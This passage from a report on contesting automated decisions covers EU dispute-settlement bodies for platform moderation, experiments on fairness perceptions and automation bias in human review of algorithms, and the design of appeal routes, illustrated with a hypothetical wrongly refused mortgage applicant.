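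Alipour and colleagues called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same comment. About one in seven actions were in disputed cases, and nearly half of those actions were in cases involving a bot. In 93 per cent of the cases where a bot acted first and a human last, a human approved the comment directly after the bot removed it. They conclude that the bots removed too much.

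Moderators restored a large number of comments, but the 93 per cent does not measure how often the bots were wrong. If a bot removes 1,000 comments and a volunteer reviews 200 of them, agreeing with the bot on 150 and restoring 50, only the 50 count as disputed, because nobody took an opposite action on the others. Every disputed case is then a reversal, even though the volunteer restored only a quarter of the comments she checked and 5 per cent of those removed.

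The communities had also chosen to publish their logs, and most dealt with politics or other controversial subjects. The researchers excluded data from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the results describe older bots. Current language models can take account of a comment's context, which word filters cannot do. The logs do show that human moderators will overrule software when they can see the comment and have the power to restore it. In most suspension disputes, the Appeals Centre's reviewers cannot see the content and do not have the power to restore it.

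### Whether platforms follow the outside decisions

Even after a full review, the result depends heavily on the platform. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five outside bodies. Some of the researchers work for User Rights and so have an interest in the system's success, but not all their figures are favourable to it. Complainants to User Rights eventually got what they wanted in 69 per cent of cases against TikTok, 53 per cent against LinkedIn and fewer than 7 per cent against Meta's platforms.

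Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, told the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna that platforms had carried out about half of the Centre's 2025 decisions to restore or remove content (*Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*). The overall share is uncertain because the Centre does not get consistent information from platforms. In the cases from the three hate speech groups, the Centre knew of only a handful where a platform had acted. In another group of disputes, it reviewed 20 racist comments about Black footballers on Instagram and found that all of them broke Meta's rules, but several stayed online.

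In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) calls Article 21 revolutionary because it offers an external review without the time and expense of a court case. Platforms have some reasons to follow the outside decisions. They must publish the share they implement, and the Digital Services Act lists following these decisions among the ways very large platforms can reduce the risks they create.

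Some disputes end before the outside body has to rule. At User Rights, the platform first sees the user's explanation and can correct its own decision. Platforms did so in 35.8 per cent of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. For a user who mainly wants an account back, a quick correction is more useful than a well-reasoned decision that the platform ignores.

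### The platforms' side

Platforms make too many decisions for people to review each one carefully in advance. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 630 million decisions in late 2025, and each employee worked 900 hours in six months, the eight platforms would need about 58,000 people for that task alone. Spending five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints would take about 4,200. This is a good argument for letting software decide first and using human time on appeals, but the much smaller workload for complaints makes it hard to justify skipping human review of them.

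Disputes taken to outside bodies bring other practical difficulties. Eder and colleagues explain that each body has its own procedures, and that some platforms struggle to trace a decision through their internal systems or compile a user's record. In Austria, a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of admissible cases. A better shared system for transferring files would help.

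Privacy is another reasonable concern. A suspended user's post may show a child or quote a private message, so a platform should know how an outside body will store the post before handing it over. YouTube began sending content to the Centre after the two reached a data-sharing agreement. But a platform can limit access or hide other people's details, and privacy does not explain why it would fail to find a post that the user has properly identified.

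Suspensions are harder to review when the user has broken the rules repeatedly. The Centre asks for the last post that led to a suspension, but the platform may have acted on a long series of violations. If a user has broken the rules nine times and the platform misjudges a tenth post, restoring the whole account could be too generous. When a TikTok user in Romania was suspended for hate speech, the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group. It recommended only restoring the post and removing the "strike" against the account, and TikTok agreed. For longer records, the reviewer also needs to see the earlier violations and must request them from the platform.

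According to the Centre, some platforms argue that Article 21 does not cover suspensions for repeated violations. This is hard to reconcile with the act, which expressly covers decisions to suspend accounts. Article 21 does have limits, however, and in the year to September 2026 the Centre closed 1,950 cases in platforms' favour after concluding from their replies that the article did not apply.

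To limit abuse of the complaint process, Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who often submit manifestly unfounded complaints and then stop handling their complaints for a time. According to Maynard, platforms reported 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. YouTube counted only about 7 million complaints in that period, or fewer than five for each suspension. That ratio needs explaining, since the penalty is reserved for people who repeatedly make groundless complaints, though YouTube may count complaints in an unusual way. Someone whom YouTube wrongly treats as an abuser can still go to an outside body, which will have to ask Google for the video.

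## Experiments on how people judge appeals and how well reviewers correct errors

Reversal rates at insurers and social media platforms cover only the decisions that people chose to contest. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people or cases to different procedures. Most experiments on automated decisions test whether a procedure feels fair, and fewer test whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes. A procedure can succeed on either measure and fail on the other. For example, a claimant may feel fairly treated by an official who listens carefully but upholds a wrong decision.

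### Why people want to be heard

Psychologists who study procedural justice ask what makes a procedure feel fair, apart from who wins. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued in 1975 that people want a say because it gives them some control over the result. For example, a tenant who can show a judge her receipts is less likely to lose her case. In 1988, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler emphasized respect more. When an official listens, people take it as a sign of their standing, which they can value even if they lose.

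*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites earlier experiments that support the second explanation. Folger found in 1977 that having a voice reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve the outcome. Lind and two colleagues found in 1990 that having a voice made a procedure seem fairer even when it came too late to change the decision, which a wish for control cannot easily explain. Other research suggests that fair procedure matters most to people who have had a bad result, as nearly everyone who appeals has.

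If people want appeals in order to correct mistakes, they should want them more when an automated system makes more mistakes, but if they want appeals as a mark of respect, they may want them just as much when the system is accurate.

### Job seekers choosing between hiring systems

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on 1,919 job seekers in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and picked the one they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed in six randomly assigned features: who made the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, or an independent check for bias.

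| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection (an appeal) | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation on request from the start | 12.9 |
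| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Job seekers chose systems with an appeal about 58 per cent of the time and systems without one about 42 per cent. Together, the two forms of human involvement raised the chance that job seekers chose a system by about 27 percentage points, nearly as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

The value of the appeal did not rise with the error rate. If 100 qualified people apply, a system with a 10 per cent error rate wrongly rejects 10 of them, and one with a 30 per cent rate wrongly rejects 30. A reviewer who reversed half of these errors would help 5 people in the first case and 15 in the second, so an applicant who cared only about mistakes should have valued the appeal considerably more in the second. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, because a study can miss a small one. Wang and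 colleagues therefore decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and tested whether the true change was likely to be that small. The result passed this test, and would have passed with a limit of 3 points.

This is good evidence against the idea that people want appeals only to correct mistakes, though it does not establish that they want respect instead. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt that an appeal will work at a company whose system makes many errors, or may assume that a company offering appeals is more accurate than it admits. Judging by the rate of pay, people spent about five minutes on the survey, and few would have multiplied the chance of a wrongful rejection by the chance of winning an appeal. They did notice the error rate, which strongly affected their choices. But the choices were hypothetical, nobody could turn down both systems,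 appealing took no time or effort, and the survey did not describe how good the review would be.

Surprisingly, the job seekers valued having AI screen applicants first almost as much as having a human decide every case. When AI screens first, the human never sees the applicants it rejects, so the human can't help those who were qualified. The 3-point difference between the two arrangements did not grow when the software made more mistakes.

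### A hearing before a machine

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) examined whether people see any point in a hearing before a computer. In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one story about a man named John Smith, who wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He always loses. The stories varied in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anybody could follow the reasoning. When the algorithm gives him a hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm to consider.

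Readers rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a scale from 1 to 7 when an algorithm decided. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points, and reasoning that people could follow raised it by 0.31. A second experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, gave similar results. The rating was 0.58 points lower for the algorithm, and a hearing and clear reasoning each added about 0.29. A hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the judge's.

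An algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But a hearing and clear reasoning also made human judges seem fairer, so a judge who offered both would still seem fairer than the algorithm.

Chen and colleagues also asked what readers believed about each decision-maker. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness between the judge and the algorithm, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and beliefs about whether John could voice his arguments for only 2 per cent. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that no unmeasured trait, such as a general suspicion of courts, shaped both a reader's beliefs and their fairness rating. The researchers adjusted for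 trust in legal authorities but could not rule out other traits.

The stories described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate, so some readers evidently did not believe the description of the algorithm. More proof of its accuracy might persuade them but may not close the whole gap. In the hiring experiment, where people knew the error rate, they valued human involvement about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants as when it wrongly rejected 20 per cent.

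John's hearing came before the decision, so it was not an appeal, and the readers were judging someone else's case. The machine in the stories also dates from 2020. A current language model could ask John why he thinks the photographs are discoloured and respond to his answer, which might make a hearing by machine seem more worthwhile or more unsettling.

### How little a human has to do

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a third kind of court, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. According to a seminar notice from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), the researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

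Overall, participants saw the mixed court as being as fair as the human one, even when the judge's scrutiny was minimal. The fairness gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), an announcement of a talk on the study, reports that Black participants rated the mixed courts less fair than White participants did.

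One possible reason is that a judge's brief look at a file reassures only people who trust judges. Huq cites studies in which racial disparities in American sentencing widened after judges gained more discretion, so Black participants might reasonably want to know more about the judge before welcoming their involvement. ACLE reports that in the first experiment the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White participants. This is consistent with the explanation.

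Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A court or company could gain considerable public approval just by having a person sign off on the algorithm's decisions.

### Who reviews, and how quickly

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional loan process, with or without an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. The right to contest made the process seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

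The type of oversight may explain this. The human in the loan scenario stepped in only when the software had little confidence in its answer, so no human would have looked at the case of an applicant whom the software confidently refused. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason their own result differed. Their participants were told who made the decision, whereas the loan scenario described a supervisor.

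Participants in the loan study also saw drawbacks in human oversight, which may have made the process seem less consistent and more open to bias. Their comments showed a tension between involving humans and getting a timely answer. Even with a right to appeal, they could feel that they had little voice or influence over the outcome.

In a 2022 experiment by Lyons and colleagues, as summarised by Wang and colleagues, rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. This makes sense for anyone who needs the money soon, since a good review is of little use to a family that has already lost the house it wanted to buy. Vaccaro and colleagues tested several appeal designs and found that none improved people's sense of fairness.

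In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied the detection of illegal holiday rentals, using a scenario based on software in Amsterdam. They interviewed 21 people who let property to tourists, then surveyed 223 people. Respondents saw a human working with software as more competent and better-intentioned than software alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who thought the decision-maker was competent and honest also tended to find the process fair.

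*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* found similar disagreement among earlier studies.

A systematic review published in 2021 includes one study in which people rated algorithms as fairer than humans for university admissions, and others in which people preferred humans for tasks that seemed to need human skills. People who had some control over the outcome also tended to rate algorithms as fairer, which is a reason to offer appeals.

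### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested for it in 150 people from Spain in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants read seven witness statements in each of three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw an assessment presented as an AI system's, which agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half saw this assessment before giving their own judgment, and the rest saw it afterwards.

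In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. But in the first two cases, where the AI was right, 63 per cent of those who saw its answer first got both right, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged unaided.

The benefit of judging first did not last. When these participants then saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, 43 per cent gave the right answer, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34 per cent at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong answer, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. Reviewers can evidently reject an AI's conclusion and still become less confident in the evidence because of it.

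A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, measured the judged probability of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who saw the AI's answer first gave an average of 28, compared with 18 for those who judged before seeing it.

Participants in these experiments were helping to make original decisions, but the results are worrying for appeals too, because a reviewer normally knows the decision under appeal before opening the file. If a machine refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 40 of those 50 appeal along with 100 of the 950 people correctly refused, wrong answers make up 5 per cent of the refusals but 29 per cent of the appeals. Seeing the machine's answer first may do more good than harm across all 1,000 cases, but it is riskier in the appeals, where a much larger share of the answers are wrong.

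Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They cite research showing that officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classifies as high risk reoffend. Many prisoners may be easy to assess, so frequent agreement does not prove that officials defer too readily. However, the officials probably do not see the 18 per cent figure when they use the software.

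### Reviewers who make changes in the wrong places

Human reviewers can also do harm by intervening. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how well 20 American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and received an estimate from a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the estimate, while others could change it.

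Predictions were slightly less accurate when participants could change the estimate, missing the pupil's true position by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when they could not. Participants who could make changes altered 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. They changed the worst estimates slightly less often than the others (60 per cent against 64) and by smaller amounts.

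Suppose the model puts a pupil at the 50th percentile and she reached the 95th. If none of the nine facts suggests that she is very good at maths, a participant has no reason to suspect a large error. In an appeal, though, the pupil could produce her school reports. Sele and Chugunova's result is therefore strong evidence against asking amateurs to adjust a model's predictions using the same information as the model, but much weaker evidence against appeals that bring in new facts.

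Most participants still wanted human oversight. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They had received no feedback on their accuracy, so they could not have known that their changes had done more harm than good.

### Professionals making real decisions

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment during the 2022 admissions season at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that scored applicants from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, so many people received a higher or lower score by chance.

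Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the luck of having the higher score shown raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the margin of error allows for a rise of about one point, which could matter because so few applicants got in. It would raise an applicant's chance by roughly a quarter, from about 4 per cent to 5.

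The officers could read essays and recommendation letters, and they treated the score as one consideration among many. This suggests that professionals with their own evidence do not always follow a machine. But admissions decisions have no agreed right answer, so the experiment could not measure whether the officers corrected the score's mistakes or disregarded it when it was right.

Lee and colleagues describe other research in which professionals did correct software. Child welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. But when Kentucky gave judges bail recommendations based on a risk score,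 judges overrode them to impose harsher terms more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

The hotline workers succeeded where the Zurich students failed, probably in part because they knew things the software did not. They were also trained for the job and making decisions about real children, so the comparison cannot show how much the extra information helped. The Kentucky judges also had training and information, but their discretion made the disparity worse.

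### What the experiments tested

Most of these experiments concerned human involvement, not appeals:

| Experiment | Where the human came in | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Original decision, and review after a rejection | Which system people said they preferred |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Original decision, with or without a hearing | Perceived fairness |
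| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Review of a recommendation before the decision | Perceived fairness |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2023 | Oversight of the original decision, and a right to contest it | Perceived fairness |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Original decision | Opinions of the decision-maker, and perceived fairness |
| Agudo and colleagues | Before the final decision | Accuracy |
| Sele and Chugunova | Before the final decision | Accuracy |
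| Lee and colleagues | Before the final decision | Whether the score changed admissions |

None of the experiments let a wrongly refused person present a case and then recorded whether the reviewer corrected the mistake. Those that included an appeal measured only opinions. Predictions about how well appeal reviewers perform therefore have to rely on a comparison with the experiments that measured accuracy, in which people had no complaint to consider and, in the laboratory experiments, no new evidence.

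### Can people tell a real review from a nominal one?

If people cannot tell a careful review from a cursory one, their satisfaction is poor evidence that a review protects them. For example, two benefit agencies might each wrongly refuse 50 people, 40 of whom appeal. Careful reviewers at the first agency correct 32 of the mistakes, leaving 18 people wrongly refused. At the second, a clerk glances at each file and corrects four, leaving 46. If people mainly care that a human looked at the case, they could rate both agencies as equally fair.

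The 2026 court experiments suggest that this could happen even when people know the review is limited. The researchers described the judge's review as either thorough or brief, and even the brief review removed the overall gap in perceived fairness. Similarly, the job seekers' preference fell by only 3 points when the human never saw the applicants the software had rejected.

Someone who has actually been refused may be harder to satisfy than a person reading about John Smith. Ruth, who lost her housing allowance because of another woman's trips, knows that she has not been abroad. If she sends in her passport and receives a letter that repeats the list of trips, she will know that nobody read her appeal properly, and her dissatisfaction would be useful evidence about the review. But a rejected job applicant cannot see the other candidates' files, and a patient may not know whether her insurer's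 doctor looked at the scan.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023) note that people tend to judge a procedure as fairer when its outcome favours them. An agency could therefore raise its fairness ratings by granting more appeals, whether or not they deserved to succeed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded evidence of what Uber's staff had done, which is a better test of protection than asking drivers whether they felt heard.

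Defenders of hearings can reply that hearings have purposes besides correcting errors. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) discuss two legal philosophers who held this view. Lon Fuller thought that a court differs from other ways of settling disputes because it lets the affected party take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron argues that such procedures treat people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". On this account, a claimant who loses after a proper hearing has still received something she was owed, and asking whether she felt heard is a sensible way to find out, in part, whether she received it.

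This is a good reason to offer a hearing even where reviewers seldom change the result, but it does not excuse a review in name only. In Fuller's account, a claimant presents arguments to someone who considers them, so a clerk who never opens the file has not given her a hearing, even if the letter is polite. An agency could honestly invite people to describe how a refusal has affected them if it made clear that the meeting could not change the decision. Ruth might appreciate the chance to speak, but she would still need the money for her rent.

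## How to design an appeal route, from notice to remedy

Huang and Grote use a hypothetical case to show how an ordinary mistake in a file can lead to a refusal. Aisha applies for a mortgage on her first home, and the bank's automated system refuses her because her debts are too high for her income. Suppose that a model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and that the bank refuses anyone who scores below 90 per cent. Aisha scores 88. The bank's file puts her monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, at 42 per cent of her income, but the true figure is 30 per cent because the file still lists a car loan that she paid off in the spring.

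Aisha's chances of putting this right depend on choices the bank made before she applied. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, get reasons but no way to test them, have nowhere to take their evidence, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected. Any one of these is enough to defeat her challenge, however good the rest of the process is.

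### Before the refusal goes out

A system can escalate a case itself, before anyone complains. A simple rule is to hand the case to a human when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of a review.

To apply the escalation rule, the bank has to decide what counts as an error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid the loan. Most refusals near the cut-off are wrong in this sense (the model gives Aisha an 88 per cent chance of repaying), but the bank accepted these errors when it set the cut-off at 90 per cent. In the second, narrower sense, a refusal is wrong if the applicant's true circumstances, properly weighed, would put her above the cut-off. The escalation rule uses the probability of this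 second kind of error.

If *p* is that chance, *H* the harm and *C* the cost of a review, the bank should order a review when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If a wrong refusal costs Aisha €2,000 in wasted survey and legal fees, and a review costs €40, the threshold is 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2 per cent. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. At that error rate, reviewing 1,000 refusals would cost €40,000 and correct 20 of the 40 mistakes, saving applicants the same amount. If reviewers also wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the sound refusals, at an average loss of €1,000 each, the threshold rises to about 5 per cent.

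The bank pays for the review but Aisha bears most of the harm, so a bank that counts only its own lost business will set the threshold too high. A regulator may therefore need to set the value of *H*.

The rule also fails when the system's estimates of its own errors are wrong. Suppose it estimates a 1 per cent chance of error for self-employed applicants, because its data include few of them, and the true figure is 6 per cent. Reviewing 1,000 of their refusals would cost €40,000 and save them €60,000, even if reviewers missed half the errors, but the rule sends none of these cases to a human. False records are even harder to detect this way. If Aisha's file had listed a much larger debt, her score might have been 60, and the system would have refused her with high confidence. Escalation by the system therefore cannot replace appeals.

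Some harms also have no sensible price. A family may lose the only house near a disabled child's school, or an applicant may suspect that the bank refused her because of her nationality. Pricing harm in euros also favours people who buy expensive houses, because their fees are higher. The bank can partly address these problems by sending certain kinds of cases to a human whatever the estimated chance of error.

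It would take less work to show Aisha her file before refusing her. Huang and Grote recommend confirming the record with the applicant, because an explanation of the model's result may not mention a faulty entry. Karusala and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* that a system could ask for more information when a case falls close to the cut-off. They modelled the idea on a housing authority in the Boston area that writes to applicants before refusing them over a criminal record. Few applicants replied, and a manager wondered whether the letters had arrived.

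### A notice that Aisha can use

If the bank refuses Aisha, "debt-to-income ratio too high" is a true reason but gives her little to check. She needs the 42 per cent figure and the list of debts behind it, because she will recognise the car loan at once. The notice should also explain what part software played, how to appeal and by when, who can help, and what will happen if she does nothing. Michigan's unemployment agency left that last point out of its questionnaire.

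Banks may worry that detailed notices will expose their models or teach people to manipulate them. Showing Aisha her own debts carries little risk of either. Revealing the exact weight of every factor would be riskier, but she does not need the weights to prove that a debt no longer exists.

Sending the notice in more than one way costs little. The Boston housing authority used certified mail, which requires a signature. Yet one woman who had followed up on her application for about a decade learned during a visit that staff had removed her from the waiting list. Karusala and colleagues suggest combining post with digital messages and letting applicants name someone else for the authority to contact, such as a case manager.

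### Three kinds of evidence

Software can generate explanations of a model's decision, but most of them do not show whether the decision was right. A counterfactual, one common type, describes a small change that would have altered the result, such as an extra €200 of monthly income. Another type, called LIME, estimates which facts push the score up or down for people similar to the applicant. If LIME indicated that asking for a larger mortgage would improve Aisha's score, she would have reason to suspect a fault in the model, but Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an implausible explanation like this shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. Nearly every model is wrong somewhere, and the refusal could still be correct.

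They identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself:

| Evidence | In Aisha's case | What she needs from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting models | Some equally good models would approve her | The results from those models |
| Wrong inputs | The file lists a car loan she has repaid | Her record, and a way to test corrected figures |
| Neglected facts | She has signed a contract for a better-paid job | A way to submit facts the model never considered |

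Developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the bank trains 100 of these models, and 65 refuse Aisha while 35 approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 models are wrong, so one picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat such disagreement as a basis for reversal. It seems to justify only a review when two-thirds of the models refuse her, though an even split would leave the bank with little reason to prefer one answer. The calculation also assumes correct inputs. If all 100 models count the car loan, they might all refuse Aisha.

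To show that a wrong input mattered, Aisha needs to know what the model would have decided with the correct one. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting applicants test a limited number of alternative inputs. If she enters 30 per cent instead of 42 and her score rises to 93, the bank can hardly call the model unreliable, since it used the same model to refuse her. Unlimited testing would let outsiders reconstruct the model or infer private information, so Huang and Grote suggest a fixed number of attempts and a case worker to help people use them well.

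A few attempts may not be enough to uncover discrimination. Aisha might get the same refusal if she changed only her sex or only her nationality in the test, but an approval if she changed both. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 other combinations to try. A regulator with full access to the model is better placed to test them than an applicant.

Aisha's new job is a neglected fact because the model has no input for a contract that starts next month. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal models make no more wrong decisions on average when they use additional facts. Real appeals differ from this ideal because Aisha chooses what to send and may leave out a new debt. The reviewer should accept the contract as evidence but also ask whether anything else has changed.

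### Enough to start a review, or enough to win

Huang and Grote separate evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. A bank statement with no car payments since April shows a serious possibility of error, so it should get Aisha a review. A closing letter from the car-loan company, together with a rerun that lifts her score above 90, should get the refusal overturned. If the bank demanded the second kind of evidence before starting a review, she would have to prove the error before anyone looked at her case. A low bar for starting a review brings in more weak appeals, but the bank can dispose of many of them quickly.

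Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases over algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025, roughly indicates how much access to evidence matters. Among the 120 cases that had ended, people succeeded in 1 of the 11 where they had no access to evidence about the system, and in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit of access. Stewart coded the cases alone and, in borderline cases, counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, which is easier for people with strong cases. Stewart also attributes much of the gap to differences in which cases reach court.

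### People who help others appeal

Aisha may understand her letter perfectly and still not appeal. In 2023, Karusala and colleagues interviewed people seeking public housing help. In villages near Chennai, in southern India, they met members of the Irula, an Indigenous community, who were applying for land deeds. In two Boston-area cities, they spoke to people seeking or trying to keep subsidised housing. Neither process used algorithms, but both showed what appealing requires of people with little money or influence.

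Near Chennai, officials sometimes asked for bribes, forgot applications or denied receiving them. Coordinators from a charity, themselves Irula, kept dated copies of the applications and asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting. They also accompanied applicants who felt unable to speak "well or courageously" to officials. If an office still did not respond, the coordinators could file a formal request for information or take the matter to the district's senior official.

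An immigrant from El Salvador living near Boston did not want to "stir up trouble" by appealing. Her case manager guided her through an appeal and she won, but she still did not understand the original refusal and said she would not appeal again. Lawyers helped by giving the authority a reason to believe the tenant. A tenant facing the loss of her home might just apologise and promise that it would not happen again, while a lawyer would present a treatment plan.

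The study cannot show how many more appeals succeed with help. Karusala and colleagues found many participants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so their sample probably under-represents people who managed or gave up on their own. But the participants faced concrete obstacles, most of which better explanations would not have removed. A bank should let Aisha appoint a representative, send that person copies of everything, and ask on the appeal form whether she wants an independent adviser to call. Reviewers should also help people without an adviser identify the facts that matter.

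### A right to reach a person

Before Aisha can appeal, she may have to deal with a chatbot. Spain's customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), bans companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service. Companies that use a chatbot must offer customers a human from the start and at any later point, and must answer 95 per cent of requests for one within three minutes on average. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same conversation or, if that takes too long, call back the same working day.

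The law covers basic services such as energy, water, transport and post, as well as larger companies in other sectors. It came into force on 28 December 2025, and KPMG (2026) reports that companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt.

It would help Aisha less than it would help someone with a wrong electricity bill. Banks mainly follow their own sector's rules, and the law's preamble rules out formal complaints to them by phone. The law also defines customers as people who have bought something, received a personalised offer or signed a contract, which may exclude an applicant the bank has just rejected. Even for customers, the article on reaching a human does not require that person to have authority to change a decision, so Aisha could reach an operator who can only repeat the refusal and be no better off than she was with the chatbot.

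### Deadlines, and what happens in the meantime

Aisha's time to appeal should run from the day she receives the notice, and the bank should accept a late appeal if she has a good reason. The Boston housing authority generally gave people ten days to respond so that homes would not stand empty. That is a serious reason for a short deadline, but ten days is very little for someone in a shelter who rarely sees their post. One staff member waited a couple of extra days before sending refusals to shelters, and the authority became more flexible when a lawyer wrote. Publishing the grounds for an extension would give people without a lawyer the same chance of getting more time.

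The organisation needs a deadline too. Under the Spanish law, companies must resolve most complaints within 15 working days and answer those about wrong charges within five days. If a complaint is incomplete, the customer gets at least ten working days to complete it. A company cannot close a complaint merely because its own deadline has passed. For Aisha, even 15 working days may be too long if the seller will wait only two weeks, so the bank should let her explain why her appeal is urgent.

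Suspending the refusal would not give Aisha a mortgage, but the bank could keep her application open and hold the interest rate it was offering when she applied. Suspension matters more when a decision takes something away, such as an existing loan or an electricity supply. The Spanish law does not let companies cut off a continuing service over a disputed matter until they have given a reasoned reply to the complaint. There are exceptions if continuing the service could endanger people or property, or if sector rules provide otherwise.

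Some people will complain only to gain time. Deciding complaints quickly reduces the benefit of doing so, and an organisation can recover an unpaid bill more easily than a family can undo the harm of a month without heating.

### What the reviewer sees first

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and can change it. In the Spanish experiments on automation bias, people who judged the evidence before seeing a wrong AI assessment did better than those who saw the assessment first, but they lost most of that advantage once they saw it. The bank could therefore tell Aisha's reviewer that the debt ratio is disputed, but withhold her score until the reviewer has checked the documents and recorded a provisional view. Hiding the score has a drawback, because the model is often right. Karusala and colleagues leave open whether reviewers should consider a contested result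 at all. Aisha's score came from a false record, so the reviewer should give it no weight until the bank has recalculated it.

The power to make enquiries may matter even more than the order of the papers. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) examines appeals by sellers whom a large online marketplace had restricted. After a first reviewer rejected the appeals, a second re-examined them. The second reviewers often reached a different result because they had checked more, for example by consulting a supplier database or testing whether an invoice was genuine. On average, they made 144 per cent more checks in cases they overturned than in those they upheld. Aisha's reviewer should be able to phone the car-loan company instead of rereading the file that caused the mistake.

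### Appeals decided by AI

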